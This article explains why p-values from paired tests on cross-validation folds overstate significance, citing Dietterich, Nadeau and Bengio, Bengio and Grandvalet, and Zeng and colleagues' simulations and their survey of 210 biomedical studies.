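# Statistical significance from cross-validation folds in machine-learning benchmarks

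## What does a p-value computed from cross-validation folds claim?

Cross-validation is the standard way to estimate how well a classification method will do on new data when data is scarce. A researcher splits the dataset into parts, trains the method on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Running two methods on the same parts gives a pair of scores for each part. Many machine-learning papers treat these pairs as repeated measurements, run a textbook significance test on them and report a p-value, which is usually too small.

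Researchers need cross-validation when datasets are small. With a million labelled examples, they can set aside a large test set and never use it during training. But Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that, among the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public machine-learning repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. Text datasets are often no bigger. PubMedQA, a set of medical questions cited over 2,500 times, has 1,000 labelled items, and the legal dataset CUAD has 510. Holding out a fifth of such a dataset leaves a test set of one or two hundred items, where a few lucky predictions can reverse a ranking of models.

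### Folds, stratification and repetition

K-fold cross-validation splits the dataset into K equal parts, called folds. Each fold serves once as the test set while the other K − 1 form the training set, so the procedure trains K models per method and produces K scores. Most researchers use five or ten folds.

Splitting a dataset into folds without regard to class can leave a fold with no examples of a rare class. In *Cross-validation*, a page of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, the developers take 50 examples, 45 of one class followed by 5 of another, and split them in order into three folds. All five rare examples end up in the last fold. Stratified K-fold cross-validation prevents this by keeping the class proportions of each fold close to those of the whole dataset, so in the same example the folds hold two, two and one of the rare examples. The developers warn that stratification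 also makes the folds more alike, which can shrink the spread of the scores without making the estimate any more certain. This affects significance tests because they estimate noise from that spread.

Repeated cross-validation runs K-fold cross-validation R times on the same dataset, reshuffling the data before each run. This gives J = K × R fold scores and shows how much a result depends on one particular split.

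In a hypothetical comparison, a researcher tests two classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 texts in three classes of 700, 260 and 40. Stratified 10-fold cross-validation gives test folds of 100 texts (70, 26 and 4 from the three classes) and training sets of 900. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, so the class of 40 counts as much as the class of 700. A fold difference is A's score minus B's on one fold. The ten fold differences average 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.040.

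Pairing, or subtracting scores fold by fold, is sound because some folds are harder than others for every method. The scikit-learn developers give an example in which two versions of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, each have scores with a standard deviation of nearly 0.08 across 100 folds. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.88, so the standard deviation of their differences is only about half as large, roughly 0.038. Pairing removes the difficulty that both methods share on a fold, but it doesn't remove dependence between folds.

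### Which question the folds can answer

"Is A better than B?" can mean several questions, which call for different data. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), Dietterich classified nine such questions by whether the researcher wants to estimate accuracy or choose between candidates, whether data are plentiful or scarce, whether the question concerns one source of data or several, and whether the object of study is a classifier or a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a classifier, and a trained model is one such classifier.

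Dietterich illustrates that last distinction with two companies. One sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. It trains a classifier once and builds it into the instrument, so it needs to know which of its trained models will make fewer mistakes on future cells. The other sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that is trained separately on each customer's mail, so it needs to choose an algorithm that usually learns well.

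With enough data for a separate test set, researchers can compare two trained models fairly simply by running both on the test set and looking at the examples on which they disagree. Without a separate test set, they can't compare the models directly. Dietterich notes that some researchers then compare the algorithms instead, reasoning that the algorithm that usually produces the better classifier has probably done so this time too.

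Fold-level tests address the question about algorithms. Ten-fold cross-validation of A trains ten different models, each on a different 900 texts, and their average score estimates how well A tends to do when trained on about that many texts of this kind, rather than how well any one of the ten models does. This corresponds to Dietterich's Question 8, which of two learning algorithms will produce more accurate classifiers when trained on datasets of the same size as a given small dataset. The question concerns training on 1,000 texts, though, and the models were trained on 900, so one has to assume that the gap between the methods changes slowly with the amount of training data. Dietterich thought this assumption reasonable in most applications but impossible to check directly at the full size.

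Eve and colleagues define the target in the same way, as the algorithm's expected performance over all the training sets of a given size that the source might have supplied, and over the algorithm's internal randomness, such as a neural network's starting weights. They count tuning as part of the algorithm, so a comparison involving method A includes any search over its settings, provided the search uses only the training folds.

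Whether A would also beat B on other kinds of text is a separate question, Dietterich's Question 9, which he called perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. Answering it requires datasets from several domains, and more folds from one collection cannot replace them. A fold-level p-value therefore applies, at best, to two algorithms, one source of data and one approximate training size.

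### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Dietterich's null hypothesis for error rates is that two algorithms, trained on the same randomly drawn training set of fixed size, produce classifiers that are equally likely to get a new example wrong when it is drawn at random from the same source. For macro-F1 on the 1,000 texts, the corresponding null hypothesis is that the fold difference would average zero over hypothetical redraws of the whole dataset.

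The observed mean difference will hardly ever be exactly zero, even when the null hypothesis is true. Dietterich lists four sources of chance variation: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. He writes that a good test should account for these and find a difference only when the algorithms would differ on average if trained on sets of that size and tested on the entire population of examples.

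Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the null hypothesis. Textbook definitions tend to mention only the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues include the other assumptions because a very small p-value is evidence against the whole set and doesn't show which one is false. The null hypothesis may be false, but the false assumption may instead be one about how the data arose, in which case the p-value can be tiny even though the two methods being compared are equally good.

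A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the methods are equal, so a p-value of 0.15 does not mean a 15% chance that they are. Nor does it measure how large or important a difference is. The American Statistical Association included both points in the six principles it published in 2016, which are listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that there is no difference, because the same data would usually be compatible with a range of nonzero differences. These misreadings are common well beyond machine learning. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found them in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. Another common error is to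 take one minus the p-value for the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed.

By convention, a researcher fixes a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and declares a difference when the p-value falls below it. If all the assumptions hold, the test will declare a difference in at most 5% of the cases where the methods are equally good. This share is the false positive rate. It is a property of the procedure over many uses and can't be determined from a single result. Power is the share of cases with a real difference in which the test detects it. A test that never declared a difference would have a false positive rate of zero but also no power, so each figure means little without the other. More observations raise power, which is a legitimate reason to want more of them, as long as they are real observations.

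### The naive paired t-test

Computing a p-value from a mean difference requires an estimate of how much that mean would vary across repeats of the whole study. This estimate is the standard error, which for J independent observations is S divided by the square root of J, where S is the standard deviation of the individual observations.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example in *Model validation in machine learning* where the formula applies as intended. They generated 100 separate datasets of 80 cases each from a known source, ran stratified 10-fold cross-validation of the same classifier on each, and kept one accuracy per dataset. The accuracies averaged 0.753 with a standard deviation of 0.060. The standard error is therefore 0.060/√100 = 0.006, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.741 to 0.765. Dividing by √100 is justified because no case contributed to more than one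 accuracy.

The naive paired t-test applies the same formula to the fold differences of one dataset. Write $d_1, \dots, d_J$ for the fold differences, $\bar d$ for their mean and $S^2$ for their variance:

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(d_j-\bar d)^2, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{S^2/J}}$$

The statistic t is the mean difference divided by its standard error. The researcher compares it with Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how t would vary under the null hypothesis if the fold differences were independent draws from one normal distribution.

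The t-test estimates the variance of the mean by dividing the variance of the J numbers by J, which is correct only if the numbers do not vary together. If they tend to err in the same direction, this estimate is too small and t comes out too large. The test also assumes normality, but independence is the more doubtful assumption because any two training sets in a 10-fold cross-validation share most of their examples.

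The Python package mlxtend can run this test with one line of code. Its documentation page, *paired_ttest_kfold_cv*, compares logistic regression with a decision tree on 150 iris flowers, and ten folds give t = −1.861 and p = 0.096. On the same page, the developers advise against using the test in practice, because the fold differences are not independent.

### One run against ten

In the comparison of A and B, one run of ten folds gives a standard error of 0.040/√10, or about 0.0126. Then t = 0.020/0.0126 = 1.58 with 9 degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.15. Most researchers would report that the difference is not significant.

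Suppose we repeat the cross-validation on new partitions of the same 1,000 texts, and the mean and standard deviation of the fold differences stay the same, so that only J changes. In practice the mean and standard deviation would vary a little, but there is no reason to expect either to shrink.

| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Fold differences (J) | Naive standard error | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
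| 1 | 10 | 0.0126 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0089 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0057 | 3.54 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0040 | 5.00 | 0.0000025 |

The p-value falls below 0.05 after the second run. After the tenth, it is about 60,000 times smaller than after the first, but the estimated advantage of A is still 0.020.

The numbers in this table are invented, but their pattern is easy to find in real output. Baygin and colleagues work through a case with 50 fold differences, a mean of 0.025 and the same standard deviation of 0.040. The naive test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. The scikit-learn comparison of the two support vector machines uses only 100 simulated points, fifty per class. Ten repetitions of stratified 10-fold cross-validation produce 100 fold differences. One machine scores 0.94 and the other 0.93 on the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive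 example above a random negative one. The naive test gives t = 2.611 and a one-sided p of 0.005. With the same mean and spread, a single run of ten folds would have given t of about 0.83 and a one-sided p of about 0.22.

A researcher who stopped after one run on the 1,000 texts would report no significant difference between A and B. One who kept rerunning the same script would report that A is better, with a p-value of a few in a million. Both would have applied the formula correctly to results from the same 1,000 labelled texts.

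## Why are the folds not independent?

All the fold differences in cross-validation come from the same 1,000 texts. Each text affects every difference, because in any split it is either in the test fold or in the training set. The naive paired t-test would be sound if each difference came from its own set of 1,000 texts.

### How folds share data

In 10-fold cross-validation of 1,000 texts, any two training sets of 900 have 800 texts in common, or 8/9 of each. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their texts, and with two folds they share none. Models trained on nearly the same texts tend to do well or badly together. If the dataset happens to contain unusually clear examples of the rare class, and method A benefits from them more than method B does, those examples will raise A's advantage in all ten folds.

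The test folds of a single run don't overlap, but each is also training data for the models tested on the other folds. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, list this as a source of dependence alongside the shared training data. The first 100 texts are test data for one pair of models and training data for the nine other pairs, so an odd batch of texts changes the scores on its own fold directly and the scores on the other folds through the models trained on it.

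Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, worked out this effect exactly for an algorithm that ignores its input and always predicts the more common of two labels in the training set. In their setup the labels are coin flips, so every such prediction has a true error rate of one half. Suppose a dataset has 500 ones and 500 zeros, split into ten folds of 100. If a test fold has 53 ones, the training set has 447 ones and 453 zeros, so the model predicts zero and gets 53 of its 100 test cases wrong. A fold with more zeros than ones also has an error rate above one half, and no fold can have one below it. If the dataset has 530 ones instead, all ten models will predict one, and their error rates will average 47%. The ten fold scores are therefore high together in some datasets and low together in others, even though all the models are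 equally good.

Repeating the cross-validation adds a third kind of overlap, because each run tests the same texts again. Two test folds of 100 texts from different runs share ten texts on average, and after ten runs every text has been tested ten times. If the 1,000 texts include a few ambiguous ones that A happens to get right and B happens to get wrong, those texts will raise A's score relative to B's in nearly every run.

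Stratified folds are still dependent. Stratification evens out the number of rare texts in each fold, but any two training sets still share 8/9 of their texts, and each fold still helps to train the other models. Stratification also doesn't remove the chance variation in the original sample, since another 1,000 texts from the same source might have included 30 rare texts or 50.

The measured effect of stratification is often small. Eve and colleagues tried it with three convolutional networks on a balanced set of tissue images, and the variance of the scores hardly changed. It did halve the variance of single-split accuracy for a fourth model, which had learned so little that it often gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its score depended on the class shares in the test fold. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show mathematically that stratified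 and ordinary K-fold cross-validation give the area under the ROC curve the same variance to leading order, provided that one extra training example barely changes the expected score.

### The variance of the mean

Let σ² be the variance of a single fold difference and ρ the correlation between two of them, both over imagined redraws of the whole dataset. Assume for now that every pair of folds has the same ρ. The variance of a mean of J numbers is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

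$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

With ρ = 0 this is the textbook σ²/J. With any positive ρ, only the second term shrinks as J grows.

The naive test has to estimate this variance from the spread of the fold differences, and that spread is itself affected by the correlation. To see how, write each fold difference as

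$$d_j=\delta+c+e_j$$

Here δ is the true difference between the methods, and c is the part of the error that all folds of one dataset have in common, with variance ρσ². The term $e_j$ is the part peculiar to fold j, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The sample variance S² depends only on how far each $d_j$ lies from the mean $\bar d$, and both δ and c drop out when one subtracts the mean. What remains is the spread of the $e_j$, so on average

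$$E[S^2]=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, state both formulas as their first lemma. The naive test uses S²/J as the variance of the mean. Dividing the true variance by the average value of this estimate gives the factor by which the test falls short:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)}{E[S^2]/J}=1+\frac{J\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The factor grows linearly with J, the number of fold differences, so even a small correlation matters when there are many folds. For ρ = 0.1, the factor is about 2.1 when J = 10 and about 12 when J = 100.

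If the fold differences are normally distributed, the false positive rate can be calculated from the factor. When the two methods are equally good, the naive t is too large by the square root of the factor. With J = 10 and ρ = 0.1, t is inflated by √2.11, or 1.45, so the test's threshold of 2.26 is equivalent to a threshold of 1.56 on a correct t statistic. A correct t would exceed 1.56 by chance about 15% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for more folds and other values of ρ.

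| Fold differences (J) | Understatement of the variance, ρ = 0.1 | False positive rate, ρ = 0.05 | False positive rate, ρ = 0.1 | False positive rate, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one run) | 2.1 times | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| 100 (ten runs) | 12 times | 43% | 57% | 70% |
| 300 (thirty runs) | 34 times | 63% | 74% | 82% |

Every column heads towards 100% as J increases, and the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured in simulations did the same.

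Treating all pairs of folds as equally correlated is a simplification. Zeng and colleagues point out that in repeated cross-validation, the correlation between folds of the same run probably differs from the correlation between folds of different runs. Both variance formulas remain correct if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs, but the false positive rates then become approximate. The average also changes as runs are added, because the share of pairs from the same run falls from 100% in a single run to 9% in ten runs of ten folds. The correlation between runs therefore soon has the most weight in the average.

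The correlation between folds of the same run can differ a good deal from the correlation between folds of different runs. If the score on a text depended only on that text and not on which other texts were used for training, folds of the same run would be uncorrelated, since they have no test texts in common. Folds of different runs would have a correlation of 0.1, because on average they share a tenth of their test texts. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test assumes this value for ten folds.

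### What more repetition measures

As the number of runs increases, the variance of the mean fold difference falls towards ρσ² but not below it. Eve and colleagues describe this limit as the covariance between two splits, and call it irreducible because it comes from having a finite dataset.

In the comparison of A and B, if ρ were 0.1, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 0.018 after one run and 0.014 after ten, and it would stay above 0.013 however many runs were added. The naive standard error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0040 over the same ten runs and would keep shrinking toward zero with more.

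Averaging over every possible split of these 1,000 texts would give a single number, A's advantage over B on this dataset, and more runs estimate that number more precisely. But it depends on which 1,000 texts were available, and another sample from the same source would give a different number. Even if the two methods are equally good in general, one will almost certainly come out slightly ahead on any particular dataset. According to Zeng and colleagues, the false positive rate rises because the naive test treats the number of folds as the sample size, and with a large enough sample any difference becomes significant, including one that exists only in these texts.

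O'Connell and Speiser prove that the variance of a cross-validated score is the sum of sampling variance, which comes from the draw of the dataset, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment of examples to folds. Every design that trains on the same fraction of the data has the same sampling variance. Repeating cross-validation with new splits reduces only the split noise.

Nadeau and Bengio proved that, for repeated random splits, the variance of the average never increases with the number of splits, so a mean over ten runs is at least as good an estimate as the result of one. Repetition becomes a problem when a researcher uses a test that treats all 100 fold differences as independent.

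### The same overlap can produce different correlations

The amount of shared data is known exactly, but it isn't enough to calculate ρ, which also depends on the learning algorithm and the data.

A classifier that always gives the same answer, whatever its training data, has uncorrelated fold scores in a single run. Its training sets overlap by 8/9, but they have no effect on it. The majority rule of Nachum and colleagues differs only in that it picks between two constant answers, and this is enough to create a correlation. For n coin-flip labels and test folds of size m, they show that the covariance between two fold error rates is approximately

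$$\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{(m-1)(2n-3m)}}$$

With 1,000 labels and folds of m = 100, the covariance between two folds' error rates is 0.00039. A single fold's error rate has a variance of 1/(4m), or 0.0025, so the correlation ρ between folds is about 0.15. The variance of the ten-fold average is then about 2.4 times that of an error rate measured on 1,000 independent test cases.

Nachum and colleagues also extend the result to algorithms that choose the rule with the fewest training errors from a set of candidates. For any such algorithm with at least two candidate rules, there is some source of data on which the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n. They prove this by putting all the data at one input where two of the rules disagree and labeling it by coin flips, which turns the algorithm into the majority rule. An independent test set of n cases would have an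 error of order 1/n, so when the number of folds grows with the dataset, cross-validation cannot match it on every source of data. This worst-case result concerns the error rate of one algorithm, so it doesn't establish how large ρ is for the macro-F1 difference between two text classifiers.

In more ordinary cases, greater overlap need not make the estimate worse. O'Connell and Speiser trace the effect of each example in its two roles, as a test case and as training data. For scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, the variance of the K-fold estimate is approximately

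$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0}{n}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of an example's effect when it is tested, $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of its effect on the models it helps to train, and $\gamma_0$ the covariance of the two. The number of folds doesn't appear in this formula, although five folds share three quarters of their training data and a hundred folds share almost all of it. The approximation requires that examples acting jointly add little variance beyond their separate effects. The majority rule on coin flips breaks this condition, since a single label matters there only when the others are nearly tied.

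The formula also shows what the naive test misses in a single run. With ten folds, S²/J averages approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\tfrac{1}{81}\sigma_T^2-\tfrac{2}{9}\gamma_0}{n}$$

The spread between folds thus reflects all of the variation from the choice of test cases but almost none from the choice of training data. When the training terms are negligible, the naive test on one run is nearly right. O'Connell and Speiser show that these terms are negligible when a model is scored with the same smooth loss it was trained to minimise, as with logistic regression judged by log-loss. The terms are generally not negligible when researchers train with one loss and report another measure, as usually happens with accuracy and F1 scores. Even negligible training terms would not justify a naive test on repeated runs.

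### Why the scores do not reveal ρ

Nadeau and Bengio describe ρ as unknown and difficult to estimate. K-fold cross-validation involves three unknown quantities: the true difference δ, the variance σ² and the correlation ρ. The fold differences supply two useful statistics, their mean, which estimates δ, and their sample variance S², which estimates σ²(1 − ρ). These statistics cannot be used to estimate σ² and ρ separately.

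In the comparison of A and B, S², the variance of the fold differences, is 0.0016. This fits a σ of 0.040 with no correlation and a σ of 0.057 with a correlation of 0.5 equally well. After ten runs, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.004 in the first case and 0.040 in the second. The observed advantage of 0.020 would then be five standard errors or only half of one, respectively.

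Computing a correlation from the fold differences doesn't help, because a researcher with one dataset sees only one value of the shared error c. If c is large and positive, all the fold differences are too high by the same amount, which looks just like a real advantage for A.

Eve and colleagues report that, according to Proposition 3 in the longer 2003 version of Nadeau and Bengio's paper, no estimator built from linear or quadratic terms in the individual test losses is unbiased in general for the variance of the average over repeated random splits. An unbiased estimator is one that is right on average.

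Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased under all distributions.

Their argument starts from the covariances between the errors on individual test cases. By symmetry, there are only three different values:

- the variance v of a single error
- the covariance w between two errors in the same fold, which come from the same trained model
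- the covariance b between two errors in different folds

For 1,000 texts in ten folds, each text shares its fold with 99 others and has 900 in other folds. The variance of the average error is therefore

$$0.001\,v+0.099\,w+0.9\,b$$

The covariance between folds has nine tenths of the weight, so even a tiny b can matter.

Suppose an unbiased estimator of the variance exists. Since the variance is made up of averages of squares and products of the errors, Bengio and Grandvalet need only consider estimators made up of squares and products of the errors. By symmetry again, such an estimator needs only three averages: the average squared error, the average product of two errors from the same fold, and the average product of two errors from different folds. If the mean error is μ, their expected values are v + μ², w + μ² and b + μ².

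To get the right amounts of v, w and b, the estimator must weight the three averages by 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too large by μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0. No set of weights can meet both requirements, so no unbiased estimator exists.

The only candidate with the right amounts of v, w and b is the square of the average error. It can't serve as the variance in a significance test, even though the null hypothesis sets the mean difference to zero and so removes the surplus μ². The test would divide the mean by its absolute value, so t would always be 1 or −1.

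Bengio and Grandvalet show that the covariance matrix of the errors has three distinct eigenvalues, each the variance of a different kind of combination of the errors. With 1,000 texts in ten folds, the dataset provides 990 independent contrasts between texts in the same fold, which bear on the first eigenvalue, and nine between folds, which bear on the second. The third eigenvalue determines the variance of the cross-validated score, but it concerns the overall average, and the dataset provides only one.

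Their proof covers errors on individual texts, while macro-F1 is defined only for a whole fold. The same algebra still applies to fold differences, with one variance and one covariance instead of three terms, and the weights again add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that repeated cross-validation has the same problem.

The theorem rules out an estimator that is exactly right on average for every possible distribution, but it allows estimators that rest on further assumptions. Nachum and colleagues cite 2020 work by Bayle and others whose variance estimates become accurate as the dataset grows, if the learning algorithm meets a stability condition. A researcher with 1,000 texts who wants a valid test must either accept such an assumption or split the data so that some of the scores come from texts that the others never used.

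## How far off are the reported p-values, and how common are they?

The formulas for the false positive rate require ρ, which cannot be estimated from the fold scores of one dataset. Experimenters can measure the rate without ρ by taking two methods known to be equally good, running the test on many fresh datasets, and counting how often it finds a significant difference.

Dietterich ran experiments of this kind on five tests in 1998. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran them on a much larger scale and checked how many published studies rely on tests that fail.

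### The 1998 experiments

Dietterich began with a simulation that involved no training. He divided an imaginary population of examples into two equal halves. One algorithm was more likely to make errors on the second half, and the other was more likely to make them on the first. Suppose the first algorithm misclassifies 5% of the first half and 15% of the second, while the other misclassifies 15% and 5%. Both have an overall error rate of 10%, so the null hypothesis is true. But if a random dataset takes 55% of its examples from the first half, the expected error rates on that dataset are 9.5% and 10.5%.

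Of the five tests Dietterich compared, the resampled t-test did worst, though it was then the most popular in machine learning. A researcher splits the dataset at random into two thirds for training and one third for testing, repeats this many times, and runs the naive paired t-test on the differences between the two algorithms' results. This test had a much higher false positive rate than the other four, and the rate rose as Dietterich added more splits. An unbalanced dataset favours the same algorithm in most of its splits, so with enough splits the advantage becomes statistically significant. He concluded that nobody should use this test.

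A test for the difference of two proportions also exceeded the 5% level in some settings. It compares the error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two classifiers on one test set of n examples, using their average p:

$$z=\frac{p_A-p_B}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

The formula treats the two error rates as independent, although both come from the same examples, and it ignores whether the classifiers fail on the same ones. Suppose one classifier gets 90 of 200 texts wrong and the other gets 70 wrong. The formula gives z = 2.04 and p = 0.04, however the errors overlap. McNemar's test uses only the texts that exactly one classifier gets wrong, so its p-value depends on the overlap. If the classifiers never fail on the same text, there are 160 such texts, split 90 to 70, and the test gives p = 0.13. If the worse classifier also makes all 70 of the better one's errors, there are only 20 such texts, all in favour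 of the better classifier, and p is about 0.00002.

The 10-fold t-test kept to the 5% level in this simulation, but the simulation could not have shown the effect of overlapping training sets. To imitate variation in training data, Dietterich shifted both algorithms' error rates by the same random amount in each fold, and pairing largely removes such a shift.

He therefore turned to real algorithms and data. He compared C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. The tasks were an artificial classification problem, recognising printed letters, and diagnosing diabetes. On each task, he weakened the better algorithm until the two had the same average error rate. He gave the nearest-neighbour classifier a poor measure of similarity on the first two tasks and made C4.5 make random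 errors on the third.

The 10-fold t-test was now the only one of the four remaining tests to exceed the 5% level, with a false positive rate of up to about 10%. On the letter task, Dietterich also found that the differences on two folds of the same cross-validation were significantly correlated, while those on folds from independent datasets were not. He suspected that the test for two proportions stayed within the 5% level on real data because most learning algorithms make their errors near the boundary between classes, and so tend to fail on similar examples.

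The 10-fold t-test also detected real differences more often than the other tests. Dietterich therefore recommended it for cases where missing a real difference would be worse than declaring a false one. He called his conclusions tentative because they were based on two algorithms and three tasks.

### Two models that are equally good by construction

Zeng and colleagues used the same algorithm twice, so they didn't need to match two different ones. They drew a dataset of, for example, 1,000 images of handwritten digits and made two copies of it. They shuffled the labels of the same percentage of images in each copy, such as 10%, but did so independently, so different images ended up with wrong labels. They then ran cross-validation on both copies with the same splits and scored all the models on the original, correct labels.

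The two sets of models differ because their training data contain different errors. The amount of noise is the same, so their expected performance is equal and any statistically significant difference between them is a false positive.

Zeng and colleagues applied this procedure to four large datasets:

- EMNIST, with 240,000 images of handwritten digits, which logistic regression classified
- UK Biobank, with brain measurements from 36,000 people, from which ridge regression predicted age
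- Covertype, with 581,012 patches of forest, which an ensemble of decision trees sorted into two types
- KEGG, with 53,414 metabolic networks, for which another tree ensemble predicted a measure of how tightly connected each network is

The samples had 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, although two of the datasets were too small for every size. Combined with ten noise levels, affecting from 10% to 100% of the labels, this made 140 conditions. The researchers ran each condition with three ways of choosing the algorithm's settings, making 420 scenarios.

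For each scenario, they sampled up to 100 datasets with no examples in common and recorded the share in which a test gave a significant result. Because the datasets didn't overlap, they could calculate an ordinary confidence interval for this share. They called a test's false positive rate inflated only when the whole interval was above 5%, which requires at least ten false positives in 100 datasets.

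### False positive rates of the naive tests

Zeng and colleagues found that after one run of 10-fold cross-validation, the naive paired t-test had an average false positive rate of about 19%, nearly four times the stated level. The rate was inflated in about 64% of the scenarios. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times, which gave 300 fold differences, the average rose to 77% and the rate was inflated in every scenario.

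The Wilcoxon signed-rank test did equally badly. It ranks the fold differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Researchers often choose it because this method doesn't need the differences to be normally distributed, but it still needs them to be independent. The sign-flip permutation test reverses the sign of each fold difference at random thousands of times and checks how often the resulting mean is as large as the real one. It also needs independent differences, and it also produced too many false positives.

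A single correlation between fold differences can explain both t-test averages. If the differences are normally distributed and equally correlated, a ρ of about 0.13 gives a false positive rate of 19% with 10 differences and 77% with 300. This ρ is slightly higher than the 0.1 that Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test assumes for ten folds. It summarises 420 very different scenarios, so it is only a rough guide to any one comparison.

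The table applies this value to the comparison of A and B.

| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Naive p-value | p-value if ρ = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.0000025 | 0.21 |

With that correlation, about one in five comparisons of equally good methods would give a naive p-value at least as small as the one after ten runs.

The design of these simulations may exaggerate the problem for ordinary comparisons. Two methods normally learn from the same labels, so a wrong label can harm both, and pairing removes some of that shared effect from the difference between them. In these simulations, each copy has its own wrong labels, which stay the same in every fold and repeat. A copy with more harmful errors is at a disadvantage throughout, which raises the correlation between folds. Dietterich compared two different algorithms that learned from the same labels, and his false-positive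 rate for a single 10-fold run was at most about 10%.

The naive tests failed again when Zeng and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different simulation scheme. The main change was that the corrected t-test, which had produced somewhat too many false positives in the original scheme, now kept to the 5% level.

### Single examples instead of folds

Some researchers run the significance test on results for individual examples instead of fold averages, so one run of 10-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples gives them 1,000 pairs instead of ten. This is possible with accuracy or squared error, but not with macro-F1, which has no value for a single example.

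Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the KEGG data, the only one of their datasets for which they had recorded a score for every example. They also examined DeLong's test, which compares two classifiers by the area under the ROC curve and assumes that predictions for different examples are independent. The test works only for two classes, so they ran it on Covertype.

| Dataset | Test | False positive rate, one run | False positive rate, 30 runs |
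|---|---|---|---|
| KEGG | Paired t-test on fold averages | 24% | 81% |
| KEGG | Paired t-test on single examples | 38% | 84% |
| Covertype | Paired t-test on fold averages | 13% | 72% |
| Covertype | DeLong's test | 21% | 77% |

The rates are probably higher because examples in the same fold share a trained model. If that model is poor, its predictions for all 100 examples suffer together. This lowers the fold's average and adds to the spread between folds, so a test on fold averages partly accounts for the effect. A test on single examples misses it because it treats the 100 results as independent. Neither test accounts for the correlation between different folds, which causes most of the error after 30 runs, so the two approaches differ little by then.

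"A paired t-test over 10-fold cross-validation" could describe either approach, so Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to state the number of folds, the number of repeats, the exact test and how many values they entered into it.

### How often published studies use these tests

To find out how common the error is, Zeng and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for articles published between June 2020 and June 2025. They searched for "cross-validation" together with words such as "outperforms" or "benchmark". They included only journals with an impact factor of 15 or more, meaning their recent articles are cited at least 15 times a year on average. Such journals tend to have the strictest statistical review, so the researchers expected the problem to be at least as common elsewhere.

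The search returned 2,400 studies, of which 1,875 compared the predictive performance of at least two models. More than half of these (1,008) did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval for the comparison. Of the remaining 867, the researchers excluded 602 because the procedure was unclear or did not use scores from cross-validation folds. They also excluded 54 that gave only confidence intervals, since few explained how they calculated them, and one whose test was invalid for an unrelated reason. That left 210 studies.

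Of the 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. The paired t-test was the most common, followed by the Wilcoxon test. The other six studies accounted for the dependence between folds, four of them with the corrected resampled t-test.

The language model Claude Opus 4.1 did the first round of screening, and the researchers checked samples of 50 studies by hand. Its answers matched theirs in all 50 cases on whether a study compared models, but in only 39 on whether the study reported a p-value or confidence interval for the comparison. Ten of the eleven errors were wrongly included studies, so two people read each of the 1,197 studies that Claude had accepted and kept 867. Two people also checked the test used in each of the final 210 studies. The other error was a wrongly rejected study, so the review probably missed some eligible studies, but there is no obvious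 reason why those would use better tests.

The share of studies with invalid tests didn't change detectably over the five years. Zeng and colleagues also found no link between invalid tests and the journal's impact factor, the strictness of its policies on statistics and transparency, or whether the researchers shared their data or code. Among fields with at least ten studies, the share ranged from 84% in neuroscience to 100% in genetics, biotechnology and biochemistry, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

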